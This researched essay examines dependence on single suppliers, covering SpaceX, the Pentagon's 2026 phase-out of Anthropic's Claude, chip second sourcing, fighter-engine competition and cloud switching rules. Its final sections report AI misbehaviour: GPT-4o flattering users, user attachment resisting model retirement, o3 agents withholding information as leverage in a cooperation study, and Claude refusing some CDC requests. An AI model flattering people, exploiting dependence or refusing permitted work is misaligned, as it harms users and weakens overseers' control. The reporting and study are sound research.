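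Dragon was the main way for NASA's astronauts to travel to and from the International Space Station. The alternatives were Russia's Soyuz and Boeing's Starliner, which had a record of technical faults. NASA was also relying on SpaceX to bring the station down safely in 2031 and to land astronauts on the Moon. SpaceX handled the vast majority of the Defense Department's launches and had a contract to build a large network of spy satellites. Its Starlink satellites had become vital to Ukraine's forces.

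On June 7 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the administration what it would do if SpaceX stopped work, and who could take over its services. Senator Warren's office (2025) put NASA's contract for carrying crew and supplies to the station at about $5 billion, and the Defense Department's awards to SpaceX since 2003 at $7.6 billion. Warren also asked whether officials had studied the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, wanted the government to seize SpaceX. A government that cannot do without a supplier may still be able to force it to work, but compulsion is a different restraint from the threat of refusal.

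The White House looked into cancelling SpaceX's contracts. Officials concluded that most of them were essential to the Defense Department and NASA, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) summarized. This is a newspaper's account of an internal review, but it fits what was publicly known about the lack of substitutes for SpaceX.

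SpaceX had a lot to lose too. Reuters put the contracts at risk at $22 billion, and Tesla, Musk's car company, lost 14% of its market value on the day of the quarrel. Refusal would therefore have hurt SpaceX, but it was not worthwhile for the government. The episode does not show whether SpaceX has taken advantage of this. Trump's complaint was about Musk's politics, and the review did not find that SpaceX had served the government badly and gone unpunished.

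Some governments had started looking for alternatives before the quarrel. In March 2025 the European Union recommended that its members develop their own satellite providers, partly because Ukraine depended on Starlink. Semafor also reported fears that tight European regulation would prevent a strong competitor from emerging. A satellite network takes years to build, so the recommendation could do little for a government that wanted to leave SpaceX in 2025.

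### Anthropic keeps two limits

Anthropic had once been in a similar position. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, later said that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" and that this was a mistake whatever one thought of the dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of how the relationship broke down. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department cleared Anthropic to support top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to integrate AI across the department. Claude also became part of the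 Maven Smart System, a program built by the software company Palantir that sorts through classified data and ranks targets. Anthropic became hard to replace as other companies built their products around Claude, an example of Williamson's fundamental transformation.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new internal AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance when they wrote existing law.

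Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI in either way, but still wanted the restrictions removed. A senior official complained that the limits left a large grey area and that the Pentagon could not negotiate with a company over individual uses. The same official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that dropping Anthropic would require an "orderly replacement".

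On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might stop Anthropic from leaving by using the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

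Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Defense Department and other agencies that relied on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth went further and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

News reports disagree about when the designation took place, because Hegseth announced it before he made it.

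| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth posts on X that he is directing the department to designate Anthropic |
| March 3 | Hegseth makes formal determinations under two separate laws |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives notice |
| March 5 | The Pentagon announces the designation and tells its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| March 19 | Anthropic receives the full determination under the second law |

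Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) treated the post as the designation, while Fatimah (2026), in *US*, reported the March 5 announcement. The last date in the table comes from Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). March 3 is the best date for the designation because Hegseth used the legal powers behind it that day. But several agencies had already cut off Claude by then, so the practical effects began with the posts.

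### Seven months to remove a model

Organizations took longer to drop Claude the more deeply it was built into their work. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Some defence technology companies soon stopped using it too, according to *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (McNamee). By March 20 the Marine Corps had decided not to use Claude in Maven, according to *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026).

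The military's main intelligence systems took much longer. The United States was fighting Iran at the time, and McNamee reported that it kept using Claude in that campaign while it waited for a replacement. On March 17 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving those operations to another model, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified work.

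Part of the delay was technical. Engineers had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could touch classified data. An expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office takes months at the Pentagon. Analysts who had spent months learning when to distrust Claude also had to start again with another model, because each model makes its own kinds of mistakes.

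Contractors' trade associations told Lin's court that the government's actions had led to terminated contracts and disrupted work, and that some members had to re-engineer products that used Claude. These groups were supporting Anthropic's case, so they had reason to stress the disruption, but one would expect companies that had adapted to a single supplier to need to rebuild products.

On September 10, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Pentagon confirmed in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) summarizes a BBC report that Claude had remained in use until early October, including in operations against Iran. The 180 days had run out on September 1, so the department finished about a month late. A former defence official told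 the BBC that such systems are not "plug and play" and that removing them is painful.

Michael also said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". That fits the BBC's sources only if the later work on Iran used Claude in a system other than Maven. He was defending a decision he had helped make, so he had a reason to describe the change as quick and easy. The BBC's sources were anonymous, but their account matches his own figures, which also show that the work was unfinished in September.

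### Why the Pentagon could leave one supplier and not the other

At least three other American companies could supply a leading AI model. Michael pointed out that the leading model changes from month to month, so a buyer that gives up the best one may not be far behind for long. But no other American company could offer a proven replacement for SpaceX's Dragon. Boeing had been trying for years to provide a second American spacecraft that NASA could depend on for human spaceflight.

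The Pentagon could leave Anthropic in seven months because other companies already had models good enough to test and the resources to adapt them for secret networks. Even with rivals available, a switch is not quick if they all have to start from nothing. Anthropic's own clearance took 18 months, longer than the whole phase-out.

The two suppliers also differed in what they could do during a switch. Musk could threaten to ground Dragon at once, but once Anthropic had delivered Claude to the department or a contractor, it could not see how people used the model, change it or shut it down. The government did not dispute this in Lin's court. Anthropic could have withheld new versions, and the D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, noted that the department relied on it for regular updates, but old versions would have kept working. Amodei had also offered to help the department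 move to another supplier, and Trump threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it did not cooperate.

A calculation shows how these differences combine. Suppose a buyer needs *T* months to bring in a replacement, and the old supplier keeps working for *P* months after the break. The buyer has no supplier for *T* − *P* months. If it loses *c* in each of those months and then gains *g* a month from being free of the old supplier, it needs *c*(*T* − *P*)/*g* months of those gains to recover its loss.

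Suppose *c* is five times *g*. If an AI model takes seven months to replace and its supplier works through a six-month phase-out, the buyer goes without for one month and recovers its loss in five months. If a spacecraft takes five years to replace and its supplier stops at once, recovery takes 25 years, or 15 years with a two-year phase-out. The five years and the ratio of *c* to *g* are invented, but the difference between the two cases is large enough that other plausible values would lead to the same conclusion. The Pentagon avoided even the one month without a model by using Claude past its own deadline.

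The Pentagon could therefore refuse to deal with Anthropic, and judged it worthwhile, but this didn't make Anthropic change its terms. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, and Anthropic regarded the two limits as essential to its founding purpose. Losing the contract even brought it some benefits. The D.C. Circuit quoted Amodei telling employees that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude had become the second most popular app in Apple's store. The threat may have had more effect on Anthropic's competitors, who could see what they would lose by refusing the Pentagon's terms.

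The party under pressure in this dispute was Anthropic, not an AI system acting for itself. Claude had no part in the negotiations, and the limits on military use were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The seven months show how long a large institution needed to remove a model that did nothing to keep its place, when its maker had offered to help and rivals were available. They are probably a poor guide to how long it would take to remove a system that was trying to stay.

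### Are the replacements as good?

Officials and contractors have said that the new models work at least as well. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men had an interest in saying so, since Michael had written the memo that justified the designation and Palantir sells the system the models run in.

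Some users were less satisfied. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official's explanation was that GenAI.mil did not let people build AI agents or use a model inside their email. Claude might have had the same limits on that platform, so the difference in time is not strong evidence that the replacements are worse models. A fair comparison would give the models the same tasks on the same system, with users who had equal time to get used to each.

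Switching can also do harm that users do not notice at first. Analysts quoted by the BBC thought that replacing a mature technology could set back the military's learning and make it less flexible. This is plausible given how much users had to relearn, but it is a prediction about the transition, and the harm would shrink as they gained experience.

The government's behaviour suggests that Anthropic remained hard to replace for some purposes. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, which it offered to selected organizations for defending computer systems. News reports cited in Lin's order indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was starting to use Mythos at about that time. Meanwhile, the department was telling its units to remove another Anthropic product. Officials may have judged that other models could do Claude's work in intelligence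 analysis but could not match Mythos at finding weaknesses in software.

The new arrangement reduces the Pentagon's dependence on any one AI company. But the department has partly replaced Anthropic with xAI, whose owner, Musk, had caused alarm a year earlier by threatening to withdraw Dragon. If he threatened to withdraw Grok, the Pentagon could turn to other models, whereas it had no substitute for Dragon.

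### A buyer escaping or a buyer punishing

Some see the dispute as a buyer escaping dependence on a supplier that had set conditions. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, took this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). It argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful military uses. Michael gave the court an example of what such control might involve, saying that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. A commander would have good reason to avoid a tool with that condition.

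On the other view, a dominant buyer punished a supplier for refusing its terms and for saying so in public. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but instead used a rarely invoked security law. Lin similarly ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process, and misused the first of the two laws.

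She relied mostly on how officials had behaved. Days before calling Anthropic a danger to national security, Hegseth had talked of declaring it essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close". It is hard to see why officials would have pursued a contract with a company they believed might sabotage their systems. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people cannot inspect.

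Lin's ruling did not settle the matter, because Anthropic was challenging the designation under the second law in the D.C. Circuit. In April that court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer financially, but gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its suppliers during a war. At the May hearing, two of the three judges seemed sympathetic to the government, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the court upheld the designation two to one on September 25. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation.

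The two courts were partly concerned with different dangers. Lin rejected the idea that Anthropic could access a working system and disable it. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority in Washington, worried that a model with too many built-in constraints might stop unexpectedly during an operation, even if no one at Anthropic did anything. In a minor incident in 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The military had its own version with fewer restrictions, which it could test before use. The incident shows that unwanted refusals occur, but it is weak evidence that they would have disrupted a military operation.

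After the two rulings, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its own contracts and bar other companies from using Claude in work for the department. But Lin had blocked both Trump's ban across the rest of the government and Hegseth's order that military contractors have no dealings with Anthropic at all. The rulings came close to letting the government refuse a partner but not impose a sanction on it. Lin said that the department was free to choose its AI supplier. The case for escape explains why the Pentagon left Anthropic, but not why a company that made, say, trucks for the army should have had to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

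The wider ban also threatened Anthropic much more than the loss of the contract did. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about what the designation might mean for them. Anthropic estimated that it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood. Hegseth's order resembled the Hanse's threat to exclude any town that traded with Flanders, because contractors that kept dealing with Anthropic risked losing their military business. In this case, though, the government organized the embargo, and its target was a single company.

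AI companies might have resisted the Pentagon's terms more effectively if they had refused them together. On February 27 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he shared Anthropic's limits on military use, but within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department. Amodei told his staff that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater". The Pentagon now had a supplier whose terms it could accept, so it no longer needed Anthropic to give way. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies later told Lin's court that punishing Anthropic would discourage professional debate about the dangers of AI. By then the Pentagon was moving its classified work to Anthropic's competitors.

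## Creating a second supplier: microchips, jet engines and rules on switching

The Pentagon could leave Anthropic because other companies had already built comparable models for their own reasons. A buyer that expects to depend on one supplier can also arrange an alternative in advance, by paying another company to develop one or insisting that the supplier license its product to a competitor. Governments can help by making switching cheaper.

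### Why Intel licensed a competitor

In second sourcing, the company that designed a chip licenses another company to make and sell it, usually for a royalty. The California Supreme Court's *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (1994) explains that computer makers often prefer chips with two suppliers because competition restrains prices and makes supply more reliable. According to Electronic Design's *A Conversation With Judge J. Barton Phelps*, IBM would use Intel's processors only if Intel provided a second source. The article dates this demand to 1986, but Intel had already signed its contract with AMD, another chip maker, in February 1982.

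Intel also hoped to make the design of its 8086 processor the market standard, which would help it sell later chips in the same family. AMD gave up a plan to enter the market with a different partner, Zilog, to work with Intel. After a bad experience with an earlier Intel agreement, AMD wanted to be sure it could make future generations of chips too. The ten-year contract let each company earn the right to make the other's chips by offering chips of its own. A formula valued the chips by size and complexity. Either side could cancel after five years with a year's notice.

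*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) explains why a monopolist might invite competition in this way. Before buyers can use a product, they often have to pay a setup cost, such as the cost of designing a computer around a processor. Once they have paid, the monopolist can raise the product's price, so buyers who expect this may never adopt it.

Suppose a chip costs 2 to make and is worth 10 a year to a computer maker for two years. By the second year the computer maker has paid its setup cost, so a sole supplier can charge the full 10. If a second company has a licence, competition lowers the second-year price to 5, and the original supplier makes half the sales and, for simplicity, receives no royalties. The table shows the highest first-year price at which the computer maker breaks even over the two years.

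| Setup cost | Suppliers in year two | First-year price | Second-year price | Original supplier's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | One | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | Two | 9 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 12 | One | No sale | No sale | 0 |
| 12 | Two | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |

When the setup cost is 6, the supplier can make up for the high second-year price by selling cheaply in the first year, and it earns more without a competitor. When the setup cost is 12, even a free chip is not enough. The supplier would have to pay customers to take it, and some would keep the money without building anything. Inviting a competitor then lets the supplier sell the chip at a profit. This fits Farrell and Gallini's conclusion that a monopolist gains from committing to future competition when setup costs are large, but can typically earn as much without that commitment when they are small.

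*Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (Shepard, 1987) assumes that a long contract could fix the price of a product but not its quality, so buyers have little reason to believe a sole supplier's promise of high quality. If two companies make the product, each has to maintain quality or lose customers to the other. Licensing a second company may therefore increase demand enough to benefit the original supplier, even if it raises the industry's costs.

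### Intel keeps the next chip to itself

The original supplier in the example does best if buyers pay their setup costs expecting a second source and then don't get one, so it would like to get rid of its competitor as soon as they have paid. If it could do so when the setup cost is 12, it would earn 9 instead of 2.5, and each computer maker would lose 5.

Intel did something similar with its 386 processor. An arbitrator found that in mid-1984 Intel decided to accept no more products from AMD, which prevented AMD from earning the right to make the 386. Intel hid this decision from AMD and the public because it feared customers would buy fewer 386s if they knew Intel would be the only supplier. In 1985 an Intel manager wrote that the company did not need a second source, "especially since everyone assumes AMD will be one". AMD kept believing in the agreement for about two years. In April 1987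 AMD asked a court to order arbitration, and Intel gave notice that it was ending the contract.

Intel said that AMD had failed to keep its side of the bargain. According to Tech Monitor, Intel complained that AMD's only relevant contribution to the processor family was a disk controller that arrived late and borrowed from an Intel design. The arbitrator agreed that Intel did not have to accept the products that would have earned AMD the 386, but he found that Intel had failed to negotiate in good faith. He also blamed AMD for waiting to reverse engineer the 386, that is, to take the chip apart and learn how to build a compatible one. AMD could have begun in July 1986, but its version did not appear until March 1991.

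The arbitrator refused to give AMD the hundreds of millions of dollars it wanted for lost 386 profits, but he gave it a permanent, royalty-free licence to any Intel technology in AMD's own 386. The California Supreme Court upheld the licence in 1994. The licence made AMD a more independent competitor than the contract would have, but only after customers had gone almost five years without a second source.

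The delay was so long partly because AMD had to work without Intel's help. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law Following "ICE" Module of Trial* (1994) contrasts reverse engineering with technology transfer, in which the original maker hands over the detailed design. Transfer is much faster, but it requires the original maker's cooperation for each new chip. A second source that depends on transfers therefore protects buyers only for the chip generations it can already make.

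### The Air Force splits its engine orders

In the 1970s Pratt & Whitney was the only supplier of engines for the US Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. Its F100 engine sometimes stalled in flight and wore out quickly. Failures were especially dangerous in the F-16, which has only one engine. *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan, 2007), testimony from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that critics also accused Pratt of high costs and of responding poorly to the government's concerns. An audit of spare parts found that the Air Force had paid $639 for a tube that should have cost $12.

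The Air Force funded General Electric's work on an alternative. *The Air Force and the Great Engine War* (Drewes 1987) recounts how the prospect of competition changed Pratt's offers before the Air Force had bought any of GE's engines. In December 1982 Pratt offered almost 2,300 engines at a fixed price, with improved terms and warranties that it had refused to give in 1977 and 1978. Pratt said the offer would save about $3 billion. But the Air Force would have had to pay to finish some of the improvements first, and it expected a better deal from letting the competition go ahead.

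In February 1984 the Air Force ordered 120 engines from GE and 40 from Pratt. Pratt had tried to discourage a split by offering much worse warranty terms for anything less than the whole order, and it almost got nothing. Officials gave it a share to keep the two companies competing. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that splitting the order cost more than giving all of it to either company. The Air Force expected to recover the extra cost through later competition, and also wanted protection in case one company's production stopped.

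According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the two companies competed every year for a share of the orders until 1994. GE's share fell from 75% in the first year to 36% in the sixth, and over those six years the companies sold almost equal numbers of engines. The Air Force could punish poor service by moving part of the next order to the other company, a threat much easier to carry out than dropping a supplier altogether.

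Estimates of the savings vary. Sullivan reported that over the first four years the Air Force spent nearly 30% less on buying engines than its baseline estimate, and about 21% less once operation and support were included. Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition*, put the savings on purchases at 11 to 18% across the Air Force competition and a smaller Navy one. Their estimate is a better guide to the effect of competition because it accounts for engines usually becoming cheaper as a factory makes more of them, but it leaves out the cost of setting up the second supplier.

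Even these savings may be hard to repeat. In *CAIG Analysis of Joint Strike Fighter Engine Alternatives* (Ahern, 2007), the Pentagon's cost analysts found that prices in the engine war had not followed the smooth path their models predicted. Studies of other defence competitions had reported results ranging from savings of about 40% to extra costs of about 20%, without counting the investment needed to create competition.

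The evidence on reliability is more favourable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an “Engine War”* (2009) points out that the Air Force mainly wanted more reliable engines, and got them. The magazine's earlier chart, *Competition Saves Money and Increases Capability*, rated the new engines twice as good as the old ones for reliability and ease of maintenance.

Competition was probably not the only reason both engine projects succeeded. Camm and Glennan (1993), in *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, attribute the success partly to low technical risk, because each company was modifying an existing engine. Pratt had also been improving the F100 before the Air Force held the competition. But Pratt's sudden offer of warranties is hard to explain without the threat from GE.

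### A spare that costs billions

The government later considered repeating the experiment with the F-35 fighter. Pratt was developing one engine for it, and GE and Rolls-Royce were developing another that would fit the same aircraft. In 2007 three official studies estimated how much competition would have to save to pay for the second engine.

| Study | Savings needed to break even |
|---|---|
| GAO (Sullivan) | 10.3–12.3% of the costs open to competition, including support |
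| Pentagon cost analysts (Ahern) | 21.1% of purchase costs |
| Institute for Defense Analyses (Woolsey and colleagues) | 40% of purchase costs, or 18% of purchase and support costs if companies competed for both |

The studies differed partly because they counted different costs. Sullivan assumed that two types of engine would cost no more to maintain than one. Woolsey and colleagues estimated that maintaining both would add $4.6 billion, because each type needs its own engineering support and software. They put the total investment at $8.8 billion and considered a 40% saving on purchases implausible, given what earlier engine competitions had achieved. The second engine was cancelled in 2011.

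Break-even figures leave out the value of insurance. Planners expected the F-35 to make up as much as 95% of American crewed fighters by 2035, so a serious fault in its only engine could ground most of the fleet. A second factory making the same engine would not have removed that risk. In the Navy's 1980s competition, for example, Pratt built engines to GE's design, so any design flaw would have affected both companies' engines.

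With chips too, copying the original makes a replacement compatible and so easier to switch to, but it can also reproduce the original's faults. AMD's version of Intel's 486 processor, for example, contained an exact copy of the microcode, the program that controls a chip's internal operations. A buyer that wants a backup without the same faults may have to accept one that is less compatible and harder to switch to.

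A first supplier may also raise its price if it expects to share the business later. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* points out that future competition reduces the first supplier's expected profit. The supplier then has less reason to start with a low price in the hope of earning more later.

### Rules that lower the cost of leaving

The European Union's Data Act is meant to make it easier for customers to leave cloud providers, which supply computing and software over the internet. Its main rules took effect on September 12, 2025. A provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to switch. The provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, though it can take up to seven months if that is technically unfeasible. Customers get at least another 30 days to retrieve their data.

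Since January 2024, providers have been allowed to charge departing customers no more than the provider's own cost of the switch. From January 12, 2027, they must not charge for switching at all, though they can still impose penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting many custom-made services, and smaller providers, from most of the switching duties under contracts signed by September 12, 2025, while keeping the limits on switching charges. Customers with custom-made services are likely to be among those who find it hardest to leave, so the exemption could weaken the rules for the customers who need them most.

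The Data Act places the strictest requirements on companies that rent out basic computing infrastructure. They must take reasonable steps to help a customer who switches to another provider get comparable results from the same inputs. Providers of other cloud services, which can include AI models, mainly have to offer open interfaces and let customers export their data. The right to export does not cover a provider's trade secrets, so a customer who leaves an AI company can take their own records but not the model.

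In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies in memo M-25-22 to avoid becoming dependent on one AI vendor. Under the memo, agencies should seek contract terms on transferring knowledge, moving data and models, licensing and transparent pricing. The memo does not apply to national security systems, so it did not protect the military from depending on Claude for classified work.

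The Air Force had used a similar approach in the engine competition, when its secretary, Verne Orr, insisted that both companies supply the technical data needed to buy spare parts from other manufacturers. A buyer is most likely to get such terms while companies are still competing for the contract.

### What a customer can take to another AI model

A customer that switches AI companies can usually take its documents, records of past use, written prompts and tests of how well a model does its job. Many AI companies accept requests in similar formats, so pointing a program to another model may take only a small change to its code. But the new model may respond differently to the same prompts, so a company that has spent months adjusting them to one model may have to repeat much of that work.

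Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a customer's own examples, ties the customer more closely to the vendor. The customer can keep the examples, but if the vendor does not release its model, the customer usually cannot take the tuned version elsewhere. To switch, it has to tune and test another model. If the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are publicly available and the licence permits it, the customer can move the tuned model to a different host.

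Replacing a model's integrations can take longer than replacing the model. An AI agent may depend on one vendor's tools for searching files or sending email, and on permissions that the customer's security staff approved for that vendor. Employees also learn which tasks they can trust a model with, as the Pentagon's analysts did with Claude. A law that lets customers export their data cannot transfer that experience to another model.

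A company can prepare by giving a second model some of its real work, though this costs money. Suppose the company would lose 5 a month without a working model and would need six months to replace its only one. If it spends 1 a month to keep a second model ready, it saves 30 whenever it has to stop using the first. Counting only this saving, the second model is worth its cost if the company expects to switch more often than once every 30 months.

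A second model is less useful as a backup if it is likely to fail at the same time as the first, for example because both run in the same data centre or learned the same mistakes from similar training data. But it may help even a company that never switches. Pratt improved its offer while the Air Force was still buying all its F-15 and F-16 engines from Pratt, and an AI vendor might do the same for a customer that could easily move its work elsewhere.

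## AI systems whose users or partners cannot easily leave

A company that keeps a second AI model ready can easily leave the first, but some people do not want a second model. GPT-4o, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2024, had many competitors, and its users could have switched at any time. Some had become so attached to it that they saw no competitor as a replacement.

### Users who would not give up GPT-4o

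On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

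Partner choice restrains a partner only if people notice bad treatment and dislike it. In this case users rewarded the behaviour that was bad for them, so a company guided only by their choices would have kept the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback. The harm from flattery may take weeks to show, and a partner can gain from cheating when detection is slow, as in the first section's example.

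In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts. It found that 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work and about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui".

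Few of the posts described moving to another company's model. Lai explains this with Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (protesting). These users believed their companion existed only inside ChatGPT, so leaving would not have brought it back and they could only protest. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services.

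Lai's sample probably exaggerates how rarely people left, because someone who quietly switched to a competitor had little reason to post under #Keep4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a much larger sample of about 57,000 posts, but they also come from the protest movement. About 11% of them concerned collective action and 10% users' rights. Neither study measured whether attached users would have tolerated worse treatment from GPT-4o, so neither shows that attachment had removed a restraint.

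Users' attachment made the model harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Training that rewards warmth could be enough to cause this, without any planning by the model. The users' threat to leave then pressures the company to keep the model and does nothing to restrain the model.

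The protests kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13. It said newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could still be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a second revolt, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The second removal was probably easier because OpenAI had first built something closer to a substitute.

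People can also lose their alternatives without becoming fond of a model. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) give the hypothetical example of radiologists who get so little practice reading scans unaided that they lose the ability to do it well. The hospital could still switch off the AI system, but each year its radiologists would be less able to do the work without it.

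### Bargaining when help is free

GPT-4o made no demands on the people who depended on it. To test whether AI systems take advantage of dependence, researchers have put AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) in settings where other agents need something from them.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) made it as easy as possible for AI agents to help each other. Ten agents, all copies of the same model, played for 20 rounds. Each agent started with its own share of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory listed which agents held each piece. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. Every agent had instructions to maximize the group's total revenue and to cooperate.

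The researchers ran each of eight models five times and compared the results with those of a simple program that always asked for what it needed and sent what others asked for. They also automated requesting and answering separately. If agents do badly when the system makes all their requests, they may be failing to share. If they do badly when the system answers all their requests, they may be failing to ask or to finish their tasks. The table gives completed tasks as a share of the number the simple program completed. The last column gives the share of the agents' private reasoning notes that mentioned withholding, leverage or putting their own tasks first.

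| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated | Notes on withholding or leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 0.1% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 39.3% |
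| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 0.3% |

OpenAI's o3 did far worse than the weaker o3-mini, although it did almost perfectly when the system answered its requests. In its notes, o3 called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip" and planned to wait for replies before sending anything. An agent might hold out for a swap in the hope of getting its own missing pieces sooner, but when ten agents did this, nearly everyone's tasks went unfinished. When the researchers gave the sender a bonus of a tenth of a task's value for each piece it sent, o3's output nearly tripled.

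Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini deliberately withheld information. The evidence is good for o3 but weaker for o3-mini, which rarely mentioned leverage and answered about 95% of requests in normal play. When requests were automated, o3-mini also failed to submit about 40% of the tasks for which it had every piece. Withholding cannot explain those failures, which may have been caused by the number of incoming messages.

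The experiment shows that a model can start bargaining without any reason to, but it does not show that dependence caused this. Every piece had a single holder at the start and gained more holders as agents shared it. Checking whether o3 refused more often when it was the only holder would not separate the effect of scarcity from that of time, because sole holders were most common in the early rounds.

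### When one agent needs the other more

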